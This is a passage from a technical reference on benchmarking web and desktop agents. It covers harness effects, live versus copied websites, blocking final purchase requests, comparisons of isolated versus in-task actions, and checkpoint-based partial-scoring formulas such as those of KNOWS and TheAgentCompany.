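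The harness also affects the score. In SeeAct, a simple harness from early 2024, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 42.33%, according to the *SeeAct* page of a Princeton University leaderboard. That is well below Operator's score, although GPT-5 came out months after Operator.

### Copies of websites and live websites

The main advantage of a self-hosted copy is that every agent gets the same website. In REAL, prices, stock and the date are fixed, and a tester can start each run from the same state. The tester can also switch on faults that are hard to arrange on a real site, such as a slow connection or a ride service that fails to find a driver. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best result in the 2025 paper, completing 41.07% of 112 tasks.

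Self-hosting causes problems of its own. WebArena's map site needed manual repairs before *Surfer 2* could use it. *Web$hell* (2026) tested on 789 of WebArena-Verified's 812 tasks because the researchers couldn't download the Wikipedia data that the other 23 need. Garg and colleagues avoid these problems by hosting REAL's sites publicly, so nobody has to install them.

Copies of websites also leave out much of what makes the web difficult. REAL logs the agent in beforehand and removes CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to keep out automated visitors. Its network is reliable unless the tester chooses to make it unreliable. *WAREX* added network errors and faulty or malicious pop-ups to WebArena, WebVoyager and REAL, and success rates dropped significantly on all three.

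On live sites the agent meets all of this without any effort from the tester. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets 153 everyday tasks, such as placing orders, booking appointments and applying for jobs, on 144 live platforms. Bot detection frequently blocked the agents, and a blocked run usually counts as a failure. That is correct for a user who wanted the task done, but misleading for a developer comparing two models, because the block may depend on the browser and the network connection. Müller lists "the stealthiest browser infrastructure" among Browser Use's improvements, so part of its score probably reflects how well it avoids detection. Benchmarks also differ in which barriers they exclude. Xue and colleagues removed sites with strong bot protection from Online-Mind2Web, whereas Zhang and colleagues excluded only the hardest barriers, such as mandatory phone codes and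 identity checks.

Live sites also change, which is why many tasks in the original Mind2Web are outdated. Xue and colleagues promise to replace Online-Mind2Web tasks that stop working. This keeps the benchmark usable, but scores from different years don't cover exactly the same tasks.

Work that was correct when an agent finished it can be wrong by the time it is judged. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 77 requests with many acceptable results, such as finding a bag under $75 that suits a full day's backpacking. A program checks what it can calculate, such as totals and file formats. A judge model compares the agent's claims with the cited pages as they stand at the time of judging, then scores the finished work against written criteria. Human scorers agreed with this judge about as well as with each other (kappa 0.628 and 0.642, on a scale where 0 is chance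 and 1 is perfect agreement). When the researchers judged one fixed set of outputs again after 30 days, prices and availability on the cited pages had changed, and the average score had fallen from 68.98% to 61.42%. Three agents that did the tasks again a month later showed no general decline, so comparisons stay fair if the judging follows soon after the runs.

### Checking a purchase without making it

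A test on a live shop can't place a real order every time, so Zhang and colleagues let the agent do everything up to the order and block the order itself. When a customer presses "Place order", the browser sends the shop an HTTP request containing details such as the product, quantity and address. For each ClawBench task, a person first completes the whole procedure and identifies the request that would make it final. During the agent's run, software in the browser monitors outgoing requests, saves a copy of any that matches the identified one, and blocks it before it reaches the shop.

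The saved request shows what the agent would have bought or submitted. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compares it with the person's request and reads the rest of the trajectory. The agent may take a different route, but the contents of the two requests must be equivalent. A black laptop fails if the person's request was for another color, even if every page looked right. In runs by people, the software blocked the final request in all 153 tasks and never blocked ordinary page loads by mistake.

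The shop never responds to the blocked request, so the test can't detect an order that the shop would have refused, for example because the item had just sold out. Blocking also stops only that one request, so anything the agent saves earlier, such as a new delivery address, still reaches the site. Zhang and colleagues therefore left out tasks with several irreversible steps, and tasks that require a real payment with no safe point to stop it.

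In an April 2026 paper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, completing 33.3% of the 153 tasks, and 68 tasks were not completed by any model. Many runs reached the final confirmation page and stopped there. GPT-5.4, which scored 92.8% on Online-Mind2Web, completed only 6.5%. Harder tasks partly explain the gap, but the model also ended 85 of its runs itself and averaged only 13 tool calls per task. All eight models ran in a harness called OpenClaw, and GPT-5.4 might have continued longer in another one.

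The judge's verdicts on GPT-5.4 also look unreliable. Zhang and colleagues report that the judge agreed with a human reviewer on 84.97% of this model's runs (130 of 153). The judge passed 10 runs, the reviewer passed 13, and they disagreed on 23. Since 10 and 13 add up to 23, the figures imply that they never passed the same run. A judge that failed every run would have agreed with the reviewer 91.5% of the time, so when success is rare, a high agreement rate is weak evidence that a judge can recognise it. The judge did far better on Sonnet 4.6, where the same arithmetic implies that the reviewer also passed 47 of the 51 runs that the judge passed.

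### Where the best agents stand in late 2026

The table gives the best recent results for which the model, harness and date are known. The tasks in the first two rows are mostly short, while those in later rows tend to need more work or have a stricter verifier.

| Test | Model and harness | Date | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's own set-up | March 2026 | 92.8% |
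| Stagehand's evaluations | Claude Fable 5 in Stagehand | June 2026 | 90.6% |
| WebArena-Verified | GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's own set-up | March 2026 | 67.3% |
| WebArena-Pro | GPT 6.1 Sol in Codex and Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | November 2026 | 62.3% each |
| EverydayBench | Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, both in Claude Code | November 2026 | 54.55% each |

Stagehand (2026), which sells browser automation software, puts Fable 5 about 14 points ahead of GPT-5.5. Raman's *Claude Fable 5 Is the New SOTA Browser Agent*, from another vendor, reports a 12-point lead on a different benchmark, where Fable 5 scored 80%. The leads are similar, but Fable 5's two scores are 10 points apart, so even one model has no single success rate on short browser tasks.

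The WebArena-Verified score isn't directly comparable with results on the original WebArena because the answer keys and checks are different. *OpAgent* (2026) led the original's leaderboard in January with 71.6%. On WebArena-Pro, scores rose quickly within the year. The best result in Kerboua and colleagues' 2026 conference abstract was 37.0%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro with at most 50 steps, compared with 62.3% in November.

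EverydayBench has only 77 tasks, so its scores have a standard error of almost 6 percentage points. The two leading Claude set-ups passed 42 tasks each, and GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex passed 38 each, a difference too small to rank them. Huang and colleagues repeated any run that crashed or timed out until one finished cleanly, whereas a user would have had to deal with the failure. The agents deliver reports, tables and files, so the test measures research and writing as well as the use of websites. Task length doesn't seem to be the main difficulty, since the best result on simple lookup tasks was 56.25%, against 76.92% on tasks that ask for a custom document or tool. Among the strongest agents, the most common research fault was a claim that the cited page didn't fully support, which a more lenient verifier would probably have accepted.

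At medium reasoning effort, GPT-6 Sol passed 32.47% of the tasks in Qwen Code and 28.57% in Codex, a difference of three tasks. Huang and colleagues conclude that the harness matters a great deal, but they compare the Qwen Code result with a Codex run at high effort, in which the model passed 38.96%.

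## The same actions tested alone and within a task

An agent can score well on ScreenSpot and badly on ClawBench. The two tests use different pages, instructions and verifiers, any of which could account for the gap, so the scores don't show whether a button is harder to press in the middle of a purchase. To find that out, researchers have to test the same action both alone and within a task.

*WebSuite* (Li and Waldo, 2024) is the clearest early attempt at this comparison. It tests agents on single elements, such as a link or a form, and on two shopping tasks that contain the same kinds of element. The two agents in the study, natbot (a text-based agent from 2022) and SeeAct (an agent from early 2024 that also uses screenshots), are long outdated, so their scores don't show what agents can do in late 2026. The design is still worth studying, partly because newer comparisons run into the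 same problems.

### How WebSuite works

Li and Waldo sort web actions into three groups. Operational actions work a control on the page, navigational actions move the agent around the site, and informational actions deal with the information on the site. In the laptop order, pressing "Add to Cart" would be operational, getting from the home page to the laptop would be navigational, and picking out the silver model among the results would be informational. Their aim is to trace every failed task to the particular action that failed.

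They therefore built their own pages, whose elements log what the agent does to them, such as clicking a link or filling in a field. Nobody has to guess from a screenshot whether a click registered. An individual task covers one kind of element, and the agent has 90 or 300 seconds, depending on the task.

Each of the two shopping tasks has a 300-second limit. Their checkpoints are page addresses, so an agent passes the item checkpoint when the browser reaches the right product's page. Li and Waldo also supply the log that a correct run should produce. If an agent misses a checkpoint, they can compare its log with the expected one to see which action is missing or wrong. The run ends automatically when the browser reaches the final page, so the agent doesn't have to recognize that it has finished.

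Each agent attempted every task eight times. In the task of ordering an item, they got this far:

| Checkpoint | natbot | SeeAct |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 8 of 8 | Passed |
| Right item opened | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Item in cart | 8 of 8 | Not reached |
| Shipping form | 1 of 8 | Not reached |

The two agents completed almost equally few orders, at most one in eight for natbot and none for SeeAct, but the checkpoints show that they need quite different repairs. natbot could find a product and put it in the cart, but it nearly always failed at the shipping form. SeeAct could search but never opened the product it was looking for.

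A developer working on SeeAct would next want to know whether the agent is bad at links in general or only in the middle of a task. The individual tests should show which.

### Links and forms

In Li and Waldo's appendix, SeeAct succeeded in 3 of 8 attempts (37.5%) on isolated links. This doesn't support their description of its performance on links alone as high, which would mean that the shopping task itself caused the trouble. Even more oddly, natbot did much better on basic forms within a task than on basic forms alone.

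| Agent and element | Alone | Within the shopping tasks | Fisher exact p |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct, links | 3 of 8 | 0 of 13 | 0.042 |
| natbot, basic forms | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0.007 |

The last column is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the setting made no difference. SeeAct, for example, passed 3 of its 21 attempts. If those three passes were scattered at random, the chance that all of them would land among the eight isolated attempts is (8/21) × (7/20) × (6/19), or about 0.042.

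So there is only weak evidence that SeeAct did worse on links within tasks. Three passes in eight attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 9% to 76%. Li and Waldo also tested many kinds of element with two agents, and so many results will probably include a large difference by chance. Correcting for only two comparisons raises SeeAct's p-value to 0.084, above the usual threshold of 0.05, while natbot's would stay below 0.05 even after correcting for seven. The paper's main results and its appendix also give different figures for menus, which is another reason not to rely on any single percentage.

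A deeper problem with the calculation is that it treats the attempts as independent. Eight runs on one page all use the same layout, so an agent that can't handle that layout may fail all eight for the same reason. Something like this seems to have happened to SeeAct, which Li and Waldo saw clicking the container around the link instead of the link itself.

Shopping sites often put each search result in a container, a box with a picture, a name and a price. Sometimes only the name is a link, and a click elsewhere in the box does nothing. If the link in the individual test had no such box around it, the box rather than the length of the task could explain SeeAct's failures within the task. Testing the same boxed link on its own would show whether it does. If SeeAct failed there too, its developer should work on grounding rather than planning.

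natbot's result is a warning against treating the isolated score as a ceiling. It seems natural that an agent that manages a basic form only a quarter of the time, with nothing else to do, can't do better halfway through a purchase. But natbot passed every time. Li and Waldo don't identify which page of the shopping tasks counts as the basic form. It can't be the shipping form in the order task, since natbot passed that only once, so "form" must cover pages of very different difficulty. A developer who relied on the isolated 25% would have been too pessimistic about one form in the shop and too optimistic about the other.

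An agent can also do better within a task for less accidental reasons. The goal may explain what a field is for, and earlier pages may contain the values that belong in it. "Enter 4 in the second box" is strange on its own, but an agent that has just read "Suite 4" in the user's address has a better idea of what to do. WebSuite was too small to show whether natbot benefited from such context.

### Joining tasks that agents can already do

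Another approach is to join short tasks that agents do well into longer ones. In *Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web*, Furuta, Matsuo and colleagues (2023) built 50 longer tasks, each from two to eight of MiniWoB's tasks on tiny web pages, and linked the instructions with "and then". An agent might have to tick some boxes, then enter a password, then close a dialog window. It succeeds only if it completes every part in the right order.

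Agents that prompted GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 averaged 94.0% on the original tasks and 24.9% on the joined ones. Small models trained on demonstrations of the original tasks averaged less on those tasks, 85.4%, but dropped only to 54.8% on the joined ones. These systems, like WebSuite's agents, are now outdated. Even then, the size of the drop depended heavily on the model. Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 in one agent raised its score on the joined tasks from 28.7% to 56.0%.

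The drop from 94.0% to 24.9% doesn't isolate the effect of joining tasks, because several other things changed too. A joined task counts as a success only if the agent completes every part. If the parts were independent and the agent completed each 94% of the time, it would succeed on 88% of two-part tasks and 61% of eight-part tasks with no loss of skill. The prompted agents also had worked examples for the original tasks but none for the combinations. Finally, a joined page contains the elements of all its parts, so there are more wrong elements to click.

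However, the true drop is presumably larger, because the score on the original tasks includes harder tasks, which most of the combinations leave out. Furuta and colleagues built 40 of the 50 combinations entirely from tasks in their easiest group, where agents averaged at least 80%. On the tasks used in the combinations, the agents would presumably have scored above 94%.

In a much cleaner comparison from the same study, Furuta and colleagues rewrote the instructions so that the parts appeared in reverse, as in "click Submit, after clicking on the 'yes' button". The page, the required actions and the conditions for success stayed the same. Changing the wording alone lowered the prompted agents' success rate from 24.9% to 18.0% and the trained models' from 54.8% to 31.0%. An isolated test usually has a short, direct instruction, which a whole task rarely has, so part of any gap between their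 results may come from how the instruction is worded.

The trained models in that study had practised only short pieces, and they handled the combinations better than the prompted agents did. More recently, *Back to Basics* (2026) reported a less encouraging result for a web agent trained on episodes containing one or two primitives, which are basic interactions with a page. After this training, the agent tended to end whole tasks early. Its median run fell from 40 actions to 8 on WebArena-Lite, and from 100 to 14 on Online-Mind2Web.

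In every training episode, "done" came after one or two interactions, so the agent had learned to stop early. The researchers retrained it on the same steps without the final "done" in each episode. The agent no longer stopped early, and on WebArena-Lite it reached the 40-action limit in 96% of runs. It completed 22.5% of the tasks, up from 20.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44). MiniWebAgent, the paper's comparison agent, completed 36.4%.

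On a separate set of tasks, removing "done" even seemed to hurt when the task ended in an answer, with a success rate of 23.8% against 34.9%. The researchers therefore also looked at the 41 tasks that need no answer, where the missing step couldn't lower the success rate. There the two versions were nearly equal, at 39.8% and 41.5%, while MiniWebAgent reached 61.0%. So stopping early wasn't the main reason the agent failed. It could carry out the individual actions, but even with more time it often didn't combine them to complete a task.

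### Chains of desktop tasks

In *ChainWorld*, Siu, Sharma and colleagues (2026) joined longer tasks and controlled more of the conditions. They built 347 chains of two to four tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop programs, and kept each task's original verifier. Although these are desktop tasks, the problem of comparison is the same as for web agents.

Such tasks can't always be joined just by putting "and then" between them, because the first might close a program that the second needs, or overwrite a file that its verifier will look for. Siu and colleagues used software to check which tasks can follow which, and then checked each chain as a whole. This seems to have worked, since only 3% of a sample of 320 failures were caused by the software or the set-up.

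The agent attempted each chain in two ways. In one, it received all the tasks in a single prompt. In the other, it received them one at a time, and the desktop stayed as the agent had left it after the previous task. The total step limit was the same in both, at 75 steps per task in the chain.

| Model | Tasks passed, all given at once | Tasks passed, given one at a time | Chains completed, all at once | Chains completed, one at a time |
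|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 49% | 63% | 15% | 31% |
| Opus 4.7 | 32% | 50% | 11% | 17% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 23% | 41% | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% | 23% | 3% | 2% |

Three of the four models completed significantly more chains when given one task at a time. The significance test compares each model's two results on the same chain and counts only the chains where they differ, so an unusually hard chain can't skew the comparison. But each model ran each chain only once in each mode, and Kimi had access to only one past screenshot.

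GPT 5.5's pass rate on the same tasks was 14 percentage points higher when it received them one at a time instead of in a single prompt, and Opus and Kimi gained 18 points each. At least two other things changed along with the presentation. An agent with a single prompt could divide its steps among the tasks as it liked, while an agent with separate prompts had at most 75 steps for each task. With separate prompts, each verifier also ran right after its task instead of at the end of the whole chain, so the agent kept its pass even if it later damaged the file.

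Longer chains weren't always harder. With a single prompt, GPT 5.5 completed 24% of two-task chains, 4% of three-task chains and 13% of four-task chains. Siu and colleagues suspect that the mix of tasks differed between lengths, and they don't treat length alone as a measure of difficulty.

Their analysis of failures helps separate problems that come from chaining tasks from those that could occur in any task. In 15% of the sampled failures with separate prompts, the agent took at most one action in a later task before declaring it done. In another 12%, it kept working on the first task and barely began the others. Both look like effects of chaining. But the most common failure, at 60% across both modes, was a near miss, such as a file with the right name but a wrong value in it. An agent can make that mistake just as easily when it is given a single task.

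Measuring how many near misses the chains added would require running the same tasks alone. Siu and colleagues show GPT 5.5's published OSWorld score beside their own results, but they warn that it covers a different selection of tasks. Only 189 of the 361 eligible tasks appear in the chains, and they fill roughly a thousand places, so each appears five or six times on average. A proper baseline would run those 189 tasks alone and weight each by how often it appears in the chains.

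### Subtasks within everyday projects

The most recent comparison, *HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026), tests the same pieces of a task both alone and within the whole task. It gives agents 32 everyday projects in a simulated world with 70 web applications. The agents can also run code, so the benchmark covers more than browser skills. People from various backgrounds supplied the projects. Each project consists of interdependent subtasks, where a later one may need a decision, a calculated value or a file from an earlier one. A whole project can take thousands of steps.

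The best model completed 31.5% of the subtasks with a minimal harness and 38.5% with a fuller one. No combination of model and harness finished a project. Chua also ran a subset of the subtasks in isolation, with identical scoring criteria, and found "substantially worse performance within complete projects than in isolation". This is stronger evidence than WebSuite provides that agents do worse on the same work when it is part of a larger task, because it comes from current models and differences in scoring criteria can't explain it.

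Chua attributes the difference to the execution horizon, meaning the length of the run. This is plausible because after a thousand steps, a model has either a very long record to search or a summary from which the harness has dropped something. But other things also change when a subtask becomes part of a project.

The last part of the laptop project, from the first table in this reference, is entering the purchase in the accounts. To test it alone, someone has to supply a completed order, and the obvious choice is a correct one. Within the project, the agent has to use the order it placed itself. If it bought the wrong model, it may enter that purchase correctly and still fail the criteria. If the agent makes the entry correctly 60% of the time and has placed the right order 60% of the time, its score on the entry falls from 60% alone to 36% within the project, even though it enters purchases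 just as accurately.

Later work can also lower a subtask's score. HandsOffBench's verifiers judge subtasks from the final state of the simulated world and the files the agent produced. In a project, an agent may complete a subtask and then accidentally undo it, for example by overwriting a spreadsheet. An isolated run that ends with the subtask has no later work that could undo it, so the same criteria catch more kinds of mistake in the project.

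These explanations call for different remedies. If long records cause the model's errors, the harness should keep better notes. If the agent builds on its own earlier mistakes, it should check each result before continuing. Better notes wouldn't help in that case, since they would still record the wrong order. The tester can't tell the two explanations apart from a gap between two scores, however large, and has to vary the starting state and the history independently.

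### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A developer may want to know whether an agent is worse at choosing "silver" in the colour box during a purchase than as an isolated action. The page should be identical in both tests, down to the containers around the links, since those containers may have caused SeeAct's trouble. The simplest way to ensure this is to take the isolated test from the whole task. The tester runs the shop on a private server, opens the laptop's page, and saves the database and the browser's state, including the login, the open tabs and any half-completed form.

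The starting state is the hardest condition to get right, because there are two reasonable choices. The isolated run can start from a correct state or from the state in which the agent's own earlier actions left the shop. The tester can also include the record of earlier actions in the model's input or leave it out. Together these choices give four kinds of run, shown here with invented pass rates:

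| State of the shop | Earlier record | Invented pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | None | 90% |
| Correct | From a correct run | 80% |
| Left by the agent | None | 65% |
| Left by the agent | The agent's own | 55% |

The first row is the usual isolated test and the last is the ordinary run within a task. With these numbers, the gap between them is 35 points. Carrying the record lowers the score by 10 points in either state, and inheriting the agent's own state lowers it by 25, so the developer should work on earlier mistakes first. In real results, the two effects would rarely add up so neatly. The record might do more harm when it contains errors, or it might help the agent notice that something has gone wrong.

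It is also better to give the agent the full request for the laptop in both tests, and to end the isolated run once the agent has chosen a colour or moved on. A tester who gives only the short instruction "Select silver" in the isolated test is comparing two different skills. The short instruction can serve as an extra test. If the agent passes with it and fails with the full request, it can operate the box but doesn't realise that it needs to.

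The verifier should check the same condition at the same moment in both tests. An event log like WebPageBench's suits this well because it records the choice of colour whether or not a purchase follows. If the verifier checked the colour right after the choice in one test and at the end of the order in the other, later actions that undo the choice could again distort the comparison. In the full run, the tester can check at both moments, and the difference between the results shows how often the agent undid a correct choice.

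The time and action limits for the part under test have to be the same in both tests, and WebSuite's time limits weren't. Its order task allowed 300 seconds for at least four checkpoints, an average of at most 75 seconds each, whereas an element tested alone had 90 or 300 seconds. A form near the end of the order also got only the time left over from the earlier pages. The tester could restart the action count when the laptop's page opens and allow the same number of actions in both tests.

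Even with all this in place, eight runs are too few. A tester needs about 62 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 70% at the usual 0.05 threshold. If all of them used one product page, they would still mostly measure how the agent handles that page, so the runs should cover different products and several shops.

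## Checkpoints and partial scores

Testing each part of a task separately, under matched conditions, takes many extra runs. Researchers can also use an agent's ordinary runs to find where it fails, by dividing the task into checkpoints and having a verifier judge each one. They can then combine the verdicts into a partial score, which measures how much of an unfinished task the agent got right. The score depends heavily on the formula used. In one recent benchmark, the same agent scored 2.7% by one measure and 70.0% by another.

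### What a checkpoint can check

Some checkpoints are pages or actions that every route to the goal must include. *WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) calls them key nodes. One of its tasks is to find top-rated upcoming adventure films on Rotten Tomatoes. A user can start from the home page or a search engine, and can filter by genre before or after sorting by popularity. But every user has to open the page of upcoming films, apply the filter and sort the list, so the task has three key nodes. The software recognises most key nodes by the page address, which changes less often than the layout.

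Pan and colleagues marked 2,439 key nodes in 542 tasks taken from Mind2Web, about 4.5 per task. They discarded another 142 tasks because the wording was ambiguous or the key nodes were hard to define. Their best agent, which ran on GPT-4, passed 48.8% of the key nodes and completed 23.1% of the tasks.

They also ran 40 of the tasks both as replayed steps and on live sites. MindAct, a model trained on Mind2Web's recordings, got 44.3% of the replayed steps right, against 28.4% for GPT-4. On the live sites GPT-4 did better, passing 41.1% of the key nodes against MindAct's 25.5%. The sample is small and the models are old, but this is direct evidence that a model can score better than another on single steps and still make less progress on whole tasks.

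Other checkpoints are states that the agent has to bring about. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a software company with its own file storage, chat and project-management sites, and includes 175 office tasks. A checkpoint might require that a file contains the right figures, or that the agent asked the right colleague a question. Most verifiers are short programs that inspect the sites and files, though some also read the trajectory. More important checkpoints are worth more points.

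When the task is to produce a document, the checkpoints are criteria for the finished work. For example, in *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) ask the agent for a slide deck on the history of video games. The title must be large, bold and dark orange, each content slide needs a citation in its lower left corner, and the bullet points must agree with the cited source.

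WebArena-Pro has criteria for both actions and outcomes. In one of its tasks, the agent has to read a project's chat history and record the new date of a client meeting in a file. Kerboua and colleagues give this task two action criteria (the agent viewed the chat, and it typed the name of the new file) and two outcome criteria (the file exists, and it gives the right date). Action criteria can reject a good run that used different actions. For example, an agent that uploaded a file already named correctly would not have typed the name, so it would pass only if the judge model accepted the upload instead.

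### Checking during the run or afterwards

WebCanvas checks for key nodes while the agent is working, and WebSuite in effect does the same using page addresses. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) introduces WebStep, a benchmark whose websites record high-level states and the changes between them in the background as the agent clicks. A developer can use such a record to see when each condition first held and whether it later stopped holding.

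Many newer benchmarks score only the end result. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, compares the final state with all of a task's checkpoints, regardless of the order in which the agent met them. This is fair to agents that work in an unusual order, but it can't show when an error happened. If the agent buys a black laptop instead of a silver one, it may never have touched the colour box, or it may have chosen silver and then reloaded the page, which reset the choice. The shop's database looks the same in both cases, although the two faults need different repairs.

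Checks made during the run miss later damage, as in ChainWorld's one-at-a-time mode. A tester who wants to know both where the agent went wrong and what the user received therefore needs checks during the run and at the end.

Some verifiers infer earlier checkpoints from later ones. In the thesis *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows*, Milsom (2025) runs all the checks after the agent has finished and gives "make-good" credit. If the final spreadsheet is correct, the agent also passes the checkpoint for reading the input files, even if the trajectory doesn't show that it read them. The inference is reasonable, since a correct spreadsheet is hard to produce without the inputs. But it raises the first checkpoint's pass rate only for runs that ended well, which distorts any comparison between early and late checkpoints.

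### The scoring formulas

The strictest score is all-or-nothing success, *S*<sub>full</sub>, which is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. Xu and colleagues wanted to reward progress while still putting most of the emphasis on finishing, so TheAgentCompany splits the credit in half:

*S*<sub>partial</sub> = 0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × *S*<sub>full</sub>

A failed run therefore always scores below 0.5, and one that earned nine points out of ten gets 0.45. The best agent in the study, which used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and had an average partial score of 39.3%. Completed tasks score 1 each, so the failed runs added nine percentage points. Before the halving, the failed runs earned about 26% of their available points on average (0.09 ÷ 0.697 ÷ 0.5). The published 39.3% is therefore higher than the success rate and lower than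 the share of the work done, which was about 48%.

UK Government BEIS's *The Agent Company*, a version of the benchmark for the testing software Inspect, reports success and the share of checkpoints passed as separate numbers instead of combining them. It also offers corrected scoring for some tasks whose original verifiers required results not specified in the instructions.

A simpler formula gives the weighted share of checkpoints that the agent passed. If checkpoint *j* has weight *w<sub>j</sub>*, and *b<sub>j</sub>* is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the score is Σ*w<sub>j</sub>b<sub>j</sub>* ÷ Σ*w<sub>j</sub>*.

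Gill and colleagues divide each checkpoint further into criteria, which they call evaluation steps. Suppose a task has *C* checkpoints, and checkpoint *j* has *n<sub>j</sub>* criteria, of which the agent meets *k<sub>j</sub>*. Their benchmark, KNOWS, has three partial scores:

- *Average successful checkpoints* (ASC) is the share of checkpoints with every criterion met, that is, with *k<sub>j</sub>* = *n<sub>j</sub>*.
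- *Average checkpoint fraction* (ACF) is (1/*C*) × Σ(*k<sub>j</sub>* ÷ *n<sub>j</sub>*), so every checkpoint counts equally.
- *Step fraction* (SF) is Σ*k<sub>j</sub>* ÷ Σ*n<sub>j</sub>*, so every criterion counts equally.

WebArena-Pro's partial score is also the share of criteria met, but Kerboua and colleagues let one criterion depend on another. If the prerequisite fails, the dependent criterion fails too, regardless of what the agent did to meet it.

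Suppose an agent has to find the silver Norden 14, order it for the office and enter the order in the accounts. Its run ends like this:

| Checkpoint | Criteria met | Criteria missed |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop found | Product page opened, price noted | None |
| Order placed | Right model, one unit, office address | Silver |
| Order entered in the accounts | Item, amount, supplier | Date, cost centre, invoice attached |

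The agent met 2 of 2, 3 of 4 and 3 of 6 criteria. The formulas give very different scores:

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing success | Four criteria missed | 0 |
| Weighted share, with weights 1, 1 and 3 | 1 ÷ 5 | 0.20 |
| ASC | 1 ÷ 3 | 0.33 |
| TheAgentCompany's rule, one point per criterion | 0.5 × 8/12 + 0 | 0.33 |
| WebArena-Pro's rule, if "item" and "amount" depend on "silver" | 6 ÷ 12 | 0.50 |
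| SF | 8 ÷ 12 | 0.67 |
| ACF | (2/2 + 3/4 + 3/6) ÷ 3 | 0.75 |

Some benchmarks convert the partial score back into a pass or fail. In *AgencyBench* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents, a task passes at 60% of the available score. If a tester applied that threshold to this run's SF, the run would count as a success even though the agent ordered a black laptop to the office.

How the designer groups the criteria also affects the result. If the designer had combined the first two checkpoints, the agent would have met 5 of 6 criteria there and 3 of 6 in the accounts. ACF would fall from 0.75 to 0.67 and ASC from 0.33 to 0, while SF would stay the same. So an ASC or ACF score from one benchmark can't be compared with one from another, even if the tasks are similar.

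### KNOWS

KNOWS has 110 tasks and 2,716 criteria. Each task has about six checkpoints and 25 criteria on average. The agent searches the live web and then builds a document (25 tasks), a slide deck (40) or a spreadsheet (45) in Google Workspace. The benchmark's makers took a median of 2.3 hours per task to produce reference answers for one version of each of 22 basic tasks.

Gill and colleagues tested three models in the BrowserGym harness, along with two browsers that have built-in agents, Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas:

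| Agent | Success | ASC | ACF | SF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet, with Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.7% | 35.4% | 70.0% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.5, page text and screenshots | 0% | 21.8% | 49.5% | 46.7% |
| ChatGPT Atlas | 0% | 21.6% | 45.4% | 40.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, page text and screenshots | 0% | 16.7% | 42.5% | 39.1% |
| GPT-5.5, page text only | 0% | 20.6% | 41.9% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, page text only | 0% | 12.6% | 31.1% | 26.4% |
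| Claude Opus 4.7, page text only | 0% | 6.4% | 17.0% | 13.6% |

Comet's 2.7% score comes from three tasks, all involving text documents. The study came out in September 2026, but models stronger than Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 already exist, so these are probably not the best scores possible today.

The table includes results for Opus 4.7 in two harnesses with access to screenshots, Comet and BrowserGym. Its ACF was 27.5 points higher in Comet than in BrowserGym, and its ASC was 18.7 points higher. Gill and colleagues conclude that the harness matters as much as the model, and suggest that Comet handles complex pages and pop-up advertisements better. However, the comparison is flawed because Comet sometimes stopped to ask for help, and the testers then told it to continue. They gave it no information, but being told to continue helps an agent that stops too early.

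For Comet, the study also breaks down 2,508 verdicts by how the verifier reached them:

| Type of check | Example | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The heading is bold | 83.2% |
| Judgment by a model | The picture suits the topic | 68.9% |
| Geometry | The citation is in the lower left corner | 65.2% |
| Match within a tolerance | A share price is close to the reference | 65.1% |
| Structure | The requested slides exist, in order | 60.8% |

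The last row is weaker evidence about agents in general than it seems, because 84 of its 124 failures come from a single basic task, in which Comet didn't create the requested slides. Comet passed 97% of the structure checks in spreadsheets and 42% in slide decks, so the average depends on the mix of documents. Another 158 criteria failed before their intended check could run, mostly because something was missing from the document. For example, an agent that leaves out a picture also fails the criteria for the picture's position and credit line.

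A further 114 failures are on criteria about which websites Comet visited. The verifier couldn't score these criteria because Comet doesn't supply a record of its browsing. Of the 114 failures, 104 are in spreadsheet tasks, where Comet's success rate was zero. Gill and colleagues also write that they checked such criteria by hand, so it isn't clear whether the missing records reduced Comet's count of completed tasks.

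Very poor work can still earn moderate partial scores. A slide with the right text, the right font and a relevant picture meets most of its criteria even if the picture covers the text. One of Comet's slide decks had an SF of 0.59 and an ACF of 0.54, although its layout was too messy to present. Its ASC of 0.14 reflects its quality better.

The verifiers also make mistakes. An expert who hadn't written them judged 100 criteria and agreed with the verifiers on 82% (kappa 0.64). On a separate set of 100 verdicts, all from judge models, the agreement was 89%. Errors of this size shift a partial score somewhat, but they can badly distort a success rate. If a verifier wrongly rejected only 2% of the criteria that a document met, independently each time, a flawless document with 25 criteria would pass just 60% of the time (0.98<sup>25</sup>). The real errors are probably less random, since the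 makers' own model answers pass every check. An agent's document is more likely to fail unfairly if it meets a criterion in a way that the verifier's author didn't foresee. Verifier errors may therefore make the low success rates somewhat lower than they should be, but they can hardly explain the whole gap between 2.7% and 70.0%.

### How many checkpoints to use

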